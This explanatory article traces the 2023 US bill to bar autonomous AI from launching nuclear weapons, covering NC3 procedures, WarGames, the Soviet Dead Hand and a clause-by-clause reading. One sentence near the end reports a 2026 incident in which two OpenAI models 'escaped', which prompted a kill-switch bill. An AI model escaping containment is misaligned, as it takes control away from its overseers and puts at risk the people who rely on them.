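# Bills drafted around specific AI catastrophe scenarios, from nuclear launch to loss of control

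## What a scenario bill is, and who decides on a US nuclear launch

The *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023* was a bill in the US Congress that would have barred the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous weapon system not subject to meaningful human control. Members of both chambers introduced it in the spring of 2023, and it never became law. Because nobody has launched a nuclear weapon this way, the bill raises the broader question of whether a law written around one imagined disaster guards against a likely danger or only a memorable one.

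A scenario is a described chain of events that ends in disaster, whereas a risk estimate is a figure for how often such disasters happen. A scenario bill is one whose operative text (the part that commands, forbids or funds something) is meant to prevent or study one described disaster, or a short list of them. Most ordinary safety law can draw on a record of harm. Officials know how many people die in car crashes, for example, and can see whether seat belts change the number. No such record exists for a nuclear launch by machine, so the people who draft and judge a bill about one have to reason from the scenario and from what they know of the launch system.

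### How a bill travels, and why sponsors want the NDAA

Any member of the House or Senate can introduce a bill. The chamber then refers it to the committee that handles the subject. Most bills end there, because the committee never votes on them and every pending bill lapses when the two-year Congress closes. The 2023 Act followed this path. The 2023 entry for the Senate version on LegiScan, a service that tracks legislation, lists only its referral to the Committee on Armed Services on May 1. The House version had 21 Democratic and 5 Republican sponsors by LegiScan's count. It went to two committees, Armed Services and Foreign Affairs, and got no further. AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, now lists the text as defunct.

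Sponsors who want more than a public gesture attach their text to another bill that is nearly sure to pass. For anything military, that bill is the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy and authorizes defense spending. The Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan staff who advise Congress, reports in its *Defense Primer* (2025) on navigating the NDAA that fiscal 2025 was the 64th consecutive year in which Congress enacted one. Partly because the bill passes so reliably, members add material to it from outside the Armed Services committees. The fiscal 2025 act was 794 pages long, so a paragraph on AI would be easy to miss.

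A sponsor has several chances to get the paragraph in. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) describes the NDAA process. The House and Senate Armed Services committees each draft a bill, which their members amend first in subcommittee and then in full committee. More amendments follow on the floor. The House has sometimes allowed hundreds, many of which it adopts in a single block, and the Senate has sometimes considered more than 100. A conference committee then usually merges the two versions, and each chamber must accept or reject the result whole. When Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the two versions of the fiscal 2027 bill in October 2026, in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, the full House had passed one and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved the other.

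Putting a clause in the NDAA has drawbacks. The two armed services committees become the gatekeepers, the Senate committee does most of its drafting in closed session, and a clause that one chamber has adopted can be reworded or dropped in conference. The House committee also usually asks for a waiver letter from the chair of any other committee whose jurisdiction an amendment touches, so a clause about the Pentagon's own weapons should pass more easily than one about commercial AI companies.

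### Which parts of a bill bind anyone

Text that survives this process may still not be binding. The findings at the start of a bill are statements of fact or opinion that explain why its sponsors want it, and they impose no legal duties.

A "sense of Congress" clause also states an opinion, and it has no force of law even inside an enacted statute, according to the Congressional Research Service's *"Sense of" Resolutions and Provisions* (2016). Foreign governments still read such clauses for shifts in American priorities, and federal agencies watch them because Congress may pass a binding provision if the agencies ignore them.

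A statement of policy is one step up and declares what US policy is. Officials are supposed to follow it, but it normally carries no penalty and often leaves them to decide what following it means. Congress chose this form when it first legislated on AI and nuclear weapons, in section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 NDAA.

A bill's binding commands begin with its operative text, and in military matters drafters prefer the funding prohibition. Presidents have long argued that Congress may not direct how they command the armed forces, but its control over money is much harder to dispute, so drafters forbid an act by forbidding anyone to spend federal money on it. The prohibition is binding, and officials who break it face sanctions under the general statutes on misuse of public funds. A penalty clause, which sets fines or prison for a named offense, is stronger still. The 2023 Act had a funding prohibition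 but no penalty clause. It needed one far less than a bill that gives orders to companies would, because AGORA classifies the act as applying to the government and hardly at all to private firms.

Definitions determine what each command covers and have no rank of their own in this order. A narrow definition can make even a strict prohibition apply to almost nothing.

A provision's legal force is also an imperfect guide to its effect. The committees that write the NDAA publish reports with it, and these sometimes direct an official to do something by a given date. Such directions are not law, but agency officials generally treat them as mandates, according to the Congressional Research Service. A dated instruction in a report may well influence the Pentagon more than an undated declaration in the statute.

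### Forbidding a scenario, studying it, testing for it

Congress can write a scenario into a bill's operative text in three ways. It can forbid the event, order someone to study it, or require AI developers to test for it.

A ban, such as the one in the 2023 Act, is the hardest kind of scenario bill to draft. The drafters must know in advance what the disaster looks like and describe it exactly enough for a lawyer to recognize it, and the ban does not cover a similar disaster they fail to describe.

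A study suits cases where Congress suspects a danger but does not yet know what form it would take. The fiscal 2022 NDAA ordered an independent review of the safety, security and reliability of nuclear weapons and the systems that control them, partly to prevent cyber risks that could lead to unauthorized or inadvertent use. The fiscal 2025 act requires a yearly report, through 2029, on the autonomous weapons that the United States approves and deploys. Neither requirement restricts anyone's conduct. A study's effect depends on who reads it and whether they act on it. Studies are also the easiest of these provisions to pass, because they cost little and offend few people.

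Compulsory testing puts the burden on the companies that build AI models. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill, relies on evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. This approach works only if someone has thought of the right test and the danger shows some sign in it before appearing in the world. It also requires a developer that Congress can regulate, which makes it a poor fit for nuclear launch, where the government itself owns the weapons and the launch system.

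### From the sensor to the launch crew

How much a ban on machine launch would change depends on what people and machines do now in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). NC3 comprises the sensors, networks, people and procedures through which the United States detects a nuclear attack and orders and carries out a launch. It includes about 250 separate systems. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, describes the task as "always/never" in *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), meaning that the weapons must always be usable when the president orders it and must never go off otherwise.

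The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on NC3 covers the equipment, and another Congressional Research Service briefing, on the authority to launch, covers the decision. Together they give this sequence for a crisis that begins with an incoming missile:

1. Infrared satellites detect the launch, and ground radars track the missile in flight.
2. A warning system combines the data to judge whether an attack is under way. It draws on two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as radar and infrared, so that a fault in one kind of sensor should not pass for an attack.
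3. The president joins an emergency conference call. On the line are the defense secretary and senior officers, among them the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who describe the apparent attack and the possible responses.
4. The president decides. A military aide always close by carries the "football", a case that reportedly holds prepared war plans. If time allows, the president can instead ask Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, to prepare something else.
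5. The president proves his identity with codes from a card, the "biscuit", and the order goes to the Pentagon and Strategic Command.
6. Strategic Command sends the order on to the bombers, submarines and missile silos, partly through relay aircraft, and the crews check that it is genuine and carry it out.

The president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the chain of communication for a launch, not the chain of command. Officers have a duty to obey only legal orders, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about an order's legality to lead more often to consultation and a changed order than to refusal.

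The source of this authority is less settled. The same briefing treats it as inherent in the president's constitutional role as commander in chief. Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* (2020) adds that it also reflects statutes, including one that lets the president direct civilian agencies to deliver nuclear weapons to the Defense Department for whatever use he thinks necessary. This matters for any launch bill because Congress can more easily put conditions on a power it helped confer.

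The argument for automating part of the chain rests mostly on how little time the president might have. A missile from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. Some analysts estimate that, after the mechanical and administrative steps, the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the warning, look over the options and choose. But the president need not decide before the missiles land, because US submarines would probably survive a first strike and bombers can leave their bases early. The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), the Biden administration's statement of nuclear strategy, denies that the United States relies on launching under attack and says there would be time for full deliberation in the most plausible crises. The Pentagon has an interest in sounding calm, but the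 submarines' ability to survive does not depend on what it says.

The United States already uses older, rule-based AI in the early steps to combine warning data from several command centers, according to participants in a February 2025 Federation of American Scientists workshop. AI could affect a launch in two ways. Officials could let it make the decision or carry out the order, or it could shape what the president believes when he decides.

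### What Pentagon policy already required in 2023

Before the 2023 Act was introduced, the executive branch had a rule for both cases, at least on paper. The posture review commits the United States to keep a human "in the loop", in all cases, "for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) traces the phrase to Pentagon weapons policy. A human is in the loop if the weapon cannot attack a target until an operator has selected and authorized it. A human on the loop supervises the weapon and can stop it, and a fully automated system has nobody in the loop.

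The word "informing" extends the rule beyond the launch itself to warning and advice. It is unclear how far the rule applies there, because the review does not define which actions are critical or what the human has to do. More than two years later, the workshop's participants knew of no agreed American guidance for judging where AI may be used in NC3.

The second document is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which the Pentagon first issued in 2012 and reissued on January 25, 2023. Its core did not change, as Garamone (2023) reported for the department in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can pick and attack targets on its own once someone has activated it. The directive does not ban such weapons, though many people think it does, a mistake the Congressional Research Service's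 *Defense Primer* (2026) on the subject corrects. It requires realistic testing and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which need not mean manual control. Most autonomous weapons also need the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of urgent military need.

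The directive has two weaknesses as a safeguard against a machine-made nuclear launch. It covers only weapon systems, so software that analyzes warning data or drafts options for the president would seem to fall outside it. Its idea of safety also comes from conventional war. It aims to reduce unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while the mission continues, and it expressly disclaims the lowest possible risk, whereas the "never" in always/never allows no acceptable level.

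Both documents are also executive policy, which the executive can rewrite. The Trump administration repeated the human-in-the-loop pledge in May 2026, according to the Arms Control Association. But CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recounts that in June a presidential memorandum ordered a new version of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days. A statute would bind later administrations until Congress changed it, and on nuclear weapons this is the main thing a bill could add to the rule the Pentagon already had.

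## How the story of a machine launching nuclear weapons reached Congress

In April 2023, four members of Congress set out to write into law a Pentagon policy that already required a human role in every nuclear launch decision. Nobody had broken the policy. Hollywood had filmed a version of the disaster they wanted to prevent, a machine launching nuclear weapons, forty years earlier. The Soviet Union put something close to such a machine into service soon after the film, and in 2019 two American defense scholars recommended that the United States do the same.

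### *WarGames* and the computer crime law

*WarGames* opened in American cinemas on June 3, 1983. It begins with a missile drill in which some Air Force officers, believing the order is real, refuse to turn their launch keys. A civilian adviser persuades the generals to take the men "out of the loop" and let a computer run the missiles. A Seattle teenager looking for unreleased video games has his home computer dial one number after another and accidentally connects to the military computer. He starts a simulated nuclear war, which the military computer continues until it tries to launch real missiles.

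The film therefore warns about both giving a machine control of nuclear launches and strangers breaking into government computers. The 2023 bill addresses machine control of launches. Washington's response in the 1980s dealt almost entirely with computer break-ins, and it is the clearest precedent for a film influencing American policy.

President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David the weekend it opened, according to New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration*. A few days later he described the plot at a White House meeting and asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether such a thing could really happen. A week later Vessey told him the problem was "much worse than you think". *Dark Territory*, the journalist Fred Kaplan's history of cyberwar, recounts the exchange in an extract on the Barnes & Noble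 site. After fifteen months of memos, studies and meetings, Reagan signed NSDD-145, a confidential directive on computer security, on September 17, 1984.

*WarGames* prompted Reagan's question, but nothing in the film points to the remedy his administration adopted. Kaplan (2016) reports that Vessey had passed the question to Donald Latham, the Pentagon's liaison to the National Security Agency (NSA) and a former NSA analyst, who became the directive's main author. NSDD-145 put the NSA, which exists to intercept foreign communications, in charge of securing the country's computers, including those of private businesses. Representative Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat and civil libertarian, would not accept a secret decree that blurred the ban on the agency's spying on Americans, and he got Congress to pass a law overriding the directive.

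A House science subcommittee under Dan Glickman of Kansas opened its own inquiry in September 1983. Its members watched a clip from *WarGames* and then heard from Neal Patrick, a 17-year-old member of the 414s, a group of young hackers from Wisconsin who had broken into computers at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory and the Sloan-Kettering cancer hospital. When a congressman asked Patrick at what point he had first questioned the ethics of the hacking, he replied, "Once the FBI knocked at my door." The group had got into Los Alamos with a password that was printed in the manufacturer's manual and that nobody at the laboratory had changed. They then created an account for themselves and named it "Joshua", after the password in the film.

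A popular film and a real break-in had reached the public within months of each other, and it is hard to say how much attention either would have drawn alone. The subcommittee's view of the danger differed from the film's. It found, in the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984), that the greatest threat came from people with authorized access, although the press dwelt on hackers. It asked for a national commission, stronger clearance procedures and more training. One witness, Donn Parker of the research institute SRI International, had files on 1,100 computer crimes but told the members that no valid statistics on the size of the problem existed. His list of the largest cases included a $21.3 million bank embezzlement and a $67 million inventory fraud, neither of which resembled the teenage hacking in the film.

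Efforts to pass a computer crime law also predated the film, as Senator Abraham Ribicoff had introduced a federal bill in 1977, six years before *WarGames* came out. Prosecutors had been relying on the mail and wire fraud statutes, which often fitted computer crimes badly. Congress passed the first computer crime statute in October 1984. Among other things, it let prosecutors bring a case without proving an interstate telephone call, according to the encyclopedia entry *Counterfeit Access Device and Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1984*. The House report on that bill does mention *WarGames*, quoting a representative of Telenet, a commercial data network, who called the film "a realistic representation" of how a personal computer could dial and enter other machines. The same report states that computer crime could not be measured but describes its potential as "immense".

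The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which Reagan signed that October, extended the 1984 statute. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986* (1986) supported the bill with estimates of financial losses and the 414s' intrusion at Sloan-Kettering. By then the committee had real cases to cite instead of a fictional one. The film played an early and fairly small part in the law. It prompted Reagan's question and gave a subcommittee an illustration, but the losses, the intrusions and the prosecutors' complaints would have existed without it. The film's other warning, about a computer in charge of the missiles, led to no comparable law.

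### The Soviet Perimeter system and an American "dead hand"

In November 1984, less than two months after Reagan signed his directive, the Soviet Union tested a system called Perimeter, which went on duty early the next year. Western writers often call it the Dead Hand. It was designed to guarantee retaliation if a surprise attack killed the Soviet leaders before they could order it.

*The Dead Hand* (2009), by the journalist David Hoffman, reconstructs how the Soviet system worked. The high command would switch it on in a crisis. Sensors would then watch for the light, shock and radiation of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the system would check whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If there had been explosions and the links had failed, the decision to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker. They could fire command rockets, which would transmit launch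 orders to the surviving missiles as they flew over the country.

Hoffman found that Soviet designers had considered a fully automatic version of Perimeter, but the leadership would not accept it, so people kept the last step. These would have been junior people with permission given in advance and no superior left to ask, so human control would have been weak. Popular accounts often go further and describe Perimeter as a machine that could end the world on its own. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on the system, defended it as a safety measure, arguing that leaders who are sure of retaliation can wait out a doubtful warning instead of firing at once. Most of this comes from former insiders, and outsiders cannot check it. A Russian commander said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty, but Russia has not disclosed how much of it is now automatic.

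In August 2019, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American scholars of nuclear strategy, proposed something similar in "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'", published in the online defense journal *War on the Rocks*. They argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles would leave a president too little time to recognize an attack, choose a response and get the order out, and that the planned modernization of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) would not solve this. They concluded that the United States might need a system based on AI, "with predetermined response decisions, that detects, decides, and directs strategic forces".

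The word "predetermined" matters most here. Under the proposal, a human being would still decide, but in advance, and the machine would apply that decision once its sensors reported an attack. But a president who decides in peacetime cannot judge whether a particular warning is false or what a particular attacker intends, and the need for those judgments is the main reason to involve a person at all.

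Luke O'Brien answered Lowther and McGiffin in the same journal in September, writing that an American dead hand "should remain a dead issue". His title also referred to Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. The same month, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said that no one would find a stronger supporter of military AI than him, but that he hesitated over its use in nuclear command and control. The submarines that would survive a first strike also weaken the argument that the time to respond to an attack is shrinking. Lowther and McGiffin made their case again in 2024.

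Their article shows that at least two serious people wanted what the 2023 bill would forbid. But they did not speak for the government, and no launch ban followed in 2019.

### The alarm of early 2023

By 2023 the public mood about AI had changed. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and a stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Its 1,300 signatories included Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, according to Al Jazeera's *AI could cause nuclear-level disaster, third of experts tell poll*. In April, Common Dreams (2023) reported that Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, had said "it's not inconceivable" that AI would wipe out humanity.

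Both outlets reported a statistic alongside these warnings, as did Fortune (2023). Its April 10 article, published about two weeks before the launch bill, reported that 36 percent of the researchers in a survey thought AI decisions could lead to "nuclear-level catastrophe".

The number had reached the press through Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023), a yearly review of the field by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, and it means less than the headlines suggested. The 327 respondents were specialists in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, and they answered in May and June 2022, months before ChatGPT was released. The statement put to them mentioned all-out nuclear war only to indicate how bad a catastrophe might be, and did not concern nuclear weapons. People who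 read only the headlines could easily have taken it for a warning about launch systems. The sponsors' press release does not mention the survey, so its influence on the bill is a guess, but it had certainly put "AI" and "nuclear" side by side in the news.

Government Executive's *Lawmakers Introduce Bill to Keep AI from Going Nuclear* (2023) describes "a flurry of new activity" on AI in Congress that month. On the day the launch bill appeared, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia wrote to the heads of several technology companies about the security of their AI systems.

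### What the four sponsors said

Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts and Representatives Ted Lieu of California, Don Beyer of Virginia and Ken Buck of Colorado announced the bill on April 26, 2023. Buck was the only Republican. In a press release reprinted by the local news site Framingham Source, they said the bill was meant to protect nuclear command and control from "any future change in policy" that would let AI make launch decisions. They quoted the Pentagon's pledge to keep a human in the loop and proposed to make it law, but did not allege that the Pentagon was building a system that would let AI make those decisions.

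The release also cites the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an expert body that Congress created in 2018. In its 2021 final report, the commission urged the United States to affirm publicly that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. It hoped Russia and China would make similar commitments, and TechYes noted this motive when explaining why anyone would ban what policy already ruled out.

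Lieu seems to have been the one who sought support from the other party. He approached Buck on the House floor with the idea, according to a Colorado Public Radio story carried by The Durango Herald. Lieu had studied computer science at Stanford, and *Congressman Ted Lieu* (Selvin, 2023) describes him as both "enthralled" by AI and "freaked out" by it. He argued that because nobody could say where AI was heading, members of Congress had a duty of "responsible foresight", and the law should keep a human in control of nuclear weapons whatever happened.

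Buck gave two reasons for the bill. He told Colorado Public Radio that everyone knew the science-fiction films in which AI seizes control and wages war, and he said much the same on Fox News. The films help explain why a Republican and three Democrats could agree on the bill so readily. His second reason was much stronger and did not depend on the films. He said that a future administration could change a policy on its own but would have to come to Congress to change a law.

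Markey said that humans alone should hold the power to launch nuclear weapons, "not robots", and told Colorado Public Radio that only the thinnest protections were in place. That is slightly inconsistent with a press release that describes a policy covering "all cases", unless he meant that the protections were easy to repeal, which was also Buck's point.

The release includes no statement from Beyer. His reasons are clearer from July 2026, when he backed a wider bill on autonomous weapons. He said then that no machine should ever have the power to decide on its own to kill a person, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This moral objection would hold even if the machine were more reliable than the officers it replaced.

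Thalen interviewed two specialists for *Lawmakers introduce legislation to prevent AI from launching a nuke*. Ian Stewart of the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies called the risk of an AI-launched weapon "generally overplayed" but thought the bill might help persuade adversaries to adopt similar rules. Nina Schick, a writer on generative AI, welcomed the bill but wanted less attention to robots losing control and more to systems already affecting hundreds of millions of people. The bill was addressed to officials who might hand a launch over to AI, and they have to obey Congress, so it isn't undermined by Thalen's joke that an out-of-control AI would probably not respect the will of Congress.

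### The film and the endorsement that came later

The Future of Life Institute released the short film *Artificial Escalation* in July 2023, almost three months after the bill was introduced, so its release did not prompt the bill. The film is set in 2032, when the United States and China have built AI into their nuclear command systems to give commanders better intelligence and more time. A crisis then runs out of control, even though humans are formally involved at every step.

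Three of the institute's leaders, Anthony Aguirre, Emilia Javorsky and Max Tegmark, explained the film in *Artificial Escalation*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They quoted Lowther and McGiffin's 2019 dead-hand proposal but attributed it only to "some experts". Their technical objections were that no real data on nuclear war exist to train such a system, and that two opposed systems could drive each other to extremes, as trading algorithms did in the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. Their main worry was that people would hand over control "under the illusion that they still have it". The sponsors' press release described a simpler danger, in which no human is involved, so anyone convinced by the film would want more than the bill offered.

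That summer, *Hollywood Talks AI*, the Future of Life Institute's newsletter for the month, discussed the institute's film alongside *Oppenheimer*, Christopher Nolan's film about the physicist who led the development of the atomic bomb, and a new *Mission: Impossible* with an AI villain. The week *Oppenheimer* opened, Markey met Kai Bird, co-author of the biography it was based on, who endorsed the measure as "a powerful signal to the world". Markey replied that Oppenheimer had "created a monster he ultimately could not contain", according to a second Fox News report.

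By then, Bird was endorsing an amendment. Markey had filed the bill's language as one of more than a dozen proposed changes to the NDAA, according to Fox News (2023), and he wanted votes for it the following week. The publicity in July may have helped the text in Congress, but it cannot explain why the text was written. The bill had received a much less famous endorsement on May 3 from the Council for a Livable World, an arms control group. The group's director, the former congressman John Tierney, praised the bill for codifying existing policy.

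### Why the bill appeared when it did

Political scientists have studied why some problems get a government's attention while others, often just as serious, do not. One of the best-known explanations is that an accident or disaster draws attention to the problem. *After Disaster* (1997), by Thomas Birkland, examines what he calls focusing events, such as oil spills and earthquakes. These events are sudden and fairly rare, cause harm or reveal the possibility of greater harm, affect a particular place or community, and become known to officials and the public at almost the same time. People who already wanted a change can then point to the damage.

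The 2023 bill had no focusing event. No computer had fired a missile or come close that spring, and the nearest real incidents, the false alarms of missile attack between 1979 and 1983, were forty years old. Counting ChatGPT would stretch the idea, because although it was sudden and everyone discovered it together, a chatbot has no obvious connection with missile silos. If any surprising product counts as a focusing event, the theory no longer rules anything out. The 414s' break-ins fit Birkland's definition much better, and so does the event behind a later bill of Lieu's. In July 2026 he and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act days after OpenAI disclosed a cyber incident in which two of its models had escaped, according to the Office of Representative Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*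 (2026).

In a 1989 article on what she called causal stories, Deborah Stone argued that a bad condition becomes a political problem when somebody tells a convincing story that people cause it and could therefore stop it. In her account, no accident has to happen first. She sorted causal stories by whether anyone guides the action and whether anyone intends the result. An earthquake is accidental because nobody guides it or intends its effects. A murder is intentional. A policy that backfires is inadvertent because someone guided the action but did not want the outcome. In a mechanical story, a device, or a person acting like one, carries out somebody else's will with nobody guiding it at the time.

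The dead hand is almost a pure case of Stone's mechanical story. Telling it that way puts the blame on whoever installs the machine, not on the machine, so the sponsors could aim at a future administration and use an ordinary funding prohibition. If they had told it as an accident, the natural remedy would have been better engineering. Stone's theory therefore explains the kind of bill they wrote better than it explains the timing, because the story had been available in much the same form since 1983. The theory also fits less well because it starts from harms people already suffer, whereas this one was imaginary.

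John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) tries to explain the timing of policy changes. It describes problems, proposed solutions and political moods as separate streams that move through government largely independently. Occasionally they meet and open a "policy window". A policy entrepreneur, someone willing to commit time and reputation to an idea, can then push through a ready-made proposal before the window closes. Latham's part in NSDD-145 looks like an example. After the president asked about a film, Latham, who had long experience at the NSA, wrote an answer that enlarged the agency.

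In 2023, the alarm over ChatGPT and the pause letter supplied the problem. The commission's 2021 recommendation and the Pentagon's own wording of 2022 supplied the solution. The politics were favorable because members of both parties wanted to be seen doing something about AI. Kingdon's theory also implies that the entrepreneurs should have been at work before the window opened, and they were. Markey and Lieu had been trying to limit launch authority for years. On April 14, twelve days before the announcement, they reintroduced a bill to stop any president from launching a nuclear first strike without the approval of Congress (Office of Senator Edward Markey, *Bill would prevent any American president from launching a nuclear first strike*, 2023). AI gave them a new occasion to limit that authority, with a Republican's support.

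This account fits the dates best of the three, although it is loose enough that it could fit nearly any bill. It also helps explain why Markey was seeking votes for a defense amendment by July. Kingdon distinguished the subjects officials are paying attention to from the much shorter list of those they are about to decide on. The alarm of 2023 put the launch ban on the longer list. To get it onto the shorter one, its sponsors needed to attach it to a bill already moving through Congress.

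## The 2023 Block Nuclear Launch Act, clause by clause

In July 2023, Markey was trying to attach the Block Nuclear Launch Act to the defense bill. The Senate version, S. 1394, has a title, nine findings, a two-part sense of Congress and one section of binding law. The binding command is a single 54-word sentence, and the findings before it are several times as long. The House version, H.R. 2894, has the same command and slightly different findings.

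### The nine findings

The bill's findings are not legally binding, but lawyers consult them when the operative text is ambiguous, as some of it is here. The findings also show which arguments the sponsors expected to persuade their colleagues.

The first finding gives the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon system. The Senate bill dates the definition to the directive of November 21, 2012, but uses the wording of the 2023 reissue. The older definition referred to a "human operator" and the newer one only to an "operator" (Human Rights Watch 2023). The House bill omits the date. The Senate bill's error has no legal effect, because the binding section adopts whichever version is in force on the day of enactment.

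The second, third and ninth findings concern the law of war. The second quotes the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, for the rule that a use of weapons is indiscriminate if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. The quoted passage refers to the "placement" of weapons, which fits missiles poorly, because it comes from the treaty's rules on mines and booby traps. The third quotes the Pentagon's Law of War Manual on the duty of commanders at every level to reduce the risk to civilians. The argument seems to be that the law assigns this judgment to people, so a machine cannot make it. The ninth finding draws the conclusion. In the House text, human control and human legal judgment are essential to comply with the law. The Senate text lists compliance, control and judgment as three essential things, without saying that compliance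 depends on the other two. Neither version addresses the possibility that a president who orders a strike on a city, with every human control in place, might break the same rule about excessive harm.

The fourth finding is a moral argument, taken from a 2021 report by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic, that robots lack the "compassion, empathy, mercy, and judgment" to treat people humanely. The argument is easiest to apply on a battlefield, where a soldier may hold fire on seeing that somebody wants to surrender. A missile crew never sees the people it kills, but a president whose own country is already in ruins might still, out of mercy, decline to kill millions more in return. An automatic system would remove that possibility.

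The fifth finding cites the government's existing pledge, in the Nuclear Posture Review, to keep a human in the loop. The sixth quotes the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which gave its reasons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its 2021 final report. The commission wanted the next posture review to pledge that only humans would authorize nuclear launches, and hoped this would calm rivals who feared a surprise attack run by AI. It admitted that nobody could verify similar pledges from other nuclear powers, but compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does something harmful because it expects the other to do the same. A government that is confident its rivals are not building risky launch systems has less reason to build one. The commission conceded in a footnote that a government might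 have other motives, for instance if its leaders trusted machines more than their own officers to carry out a launch order.

The sponsors said their bill followed through on the commission's recommendation, which is only roughly true. The commission asked for a declaration, not a statute, and the Pentagon had already made that declaration in 2022. The commission also recommended seeking similar commitments from Russia and China, but no clause of the bill directs anyone to do that. No American statute on the subject was yet in force in November 2024, when Xi Jinping, China's leader, agreed on the need for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, according to the encyclopedia article *Nuclear command and control*.

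The commission also opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons, judging that well-tested ones could comply with the law of war if a human commander authorized their use. Human Rights Watch has campaigned for years to ban them. By citing both, the sponsors gave members a reason to sign on whether they distrusted military AI in general or wanted more of it everywhere except in the launch decision.

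The seventh finding quotes the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the State Department issued on February 16, 2023. The declaration was a set of principles for other governments to endorse, not a treaty. Its line on human control of decisions about nuclear weapons ends with "nuclear weapons employment" (Depp 2024, *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism*), but the sponsors left out "employment". Without that word, the principle would cover any decision about nuclear weapons, including where to base them. The line closely follows one that the United States had already agreed with Britain and France. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, lists the three countries' 2022 working paper among the few international documents that touch on AI in nuclear forces, and found no framework devoted to the subject.

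No other country publicly joined the February declaration. The United States issued a revised version that November, which more than 50 countries came to endorse, but it has no line on nuclear weapons. Depp explains that many of the signatories felt that agreeing to constrain nuclear weapons would legitimize them. AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023) deals instead with oversight, testing and training. The sponsors' seventh finding therefore rested on a commitment that the State Department gave up about six months after they introduced the bill.

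The eighth finding lists the effects of a large nuclear war, including millions of deaths, firestorms, failed harvests and a catastrophic change in climate. These effects would be the same whether a president or a machine started the war. None of the nine findings gives the likelihood of such a disaster, and the sponsors did not state anywhere in the bill that a system of the kind they feared existed or that anyone was planning one.

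### From the story to the prohibition

The sense of Congress section states that lethal autonomous nuclear weapons without meaningful human control "cannot properly adhere to international humanitarian law" and that AI should not make any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The second statement is the bill's plainest description of the scenario, but it has no legal force.

Section 4, the bill's operative clause, forbids federal officials to commit or spend money in any fiscal year on launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous weapons system, or on having one select or engage targets for such a launch, if the system is "not subject to meaningful human control". Because the ban covers every fiscal year, it would not lapse like the restrictions that Congress has to renew annually.

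The words "artificial intelligence" appear in the title, in the sense of Congress and, within the findings, only in the names of the commission and the political declaration. Section 4 does not use them, so its prohibition could cover a launch system built from 1980s sensors and simple rules, without any AI. It does not cover even the most advanced AI model if the model is not part of a weapon system. The drafters also avoided having to define AI, which is difficult, by borrowing a definition of autonomous weapons systems that Pentagon lawyers already knew.

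| Element of the story | Words in the bill | Where they stand |
|---|---|---|
| The machine | "artificial intelligence" | Title and sense of Congress, without legal force |
| The machine, as a legal category | "autonomous weapons system" | Section 4, binding |
| The decision | "any decision to launch" | Sense of Congress only |
| The launch | "to launch a nuclear weapon"; "select or engage targets" | Section 4, binding |
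| The missing human | "not subject to meaningful human control" | Sense of Congress, and section 4, where it binds |
| Whoever installs the machine | "None of the funds" | Section 4, binding |

The binding text has no provision on the decision to launch, which is central to the scenario. Section 4 covers launching and targeting, and a machine's part in the decision matters there only if the machine is also a weapon system. In June 2026, a Senate committee included the decision itself in a proposed ban, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

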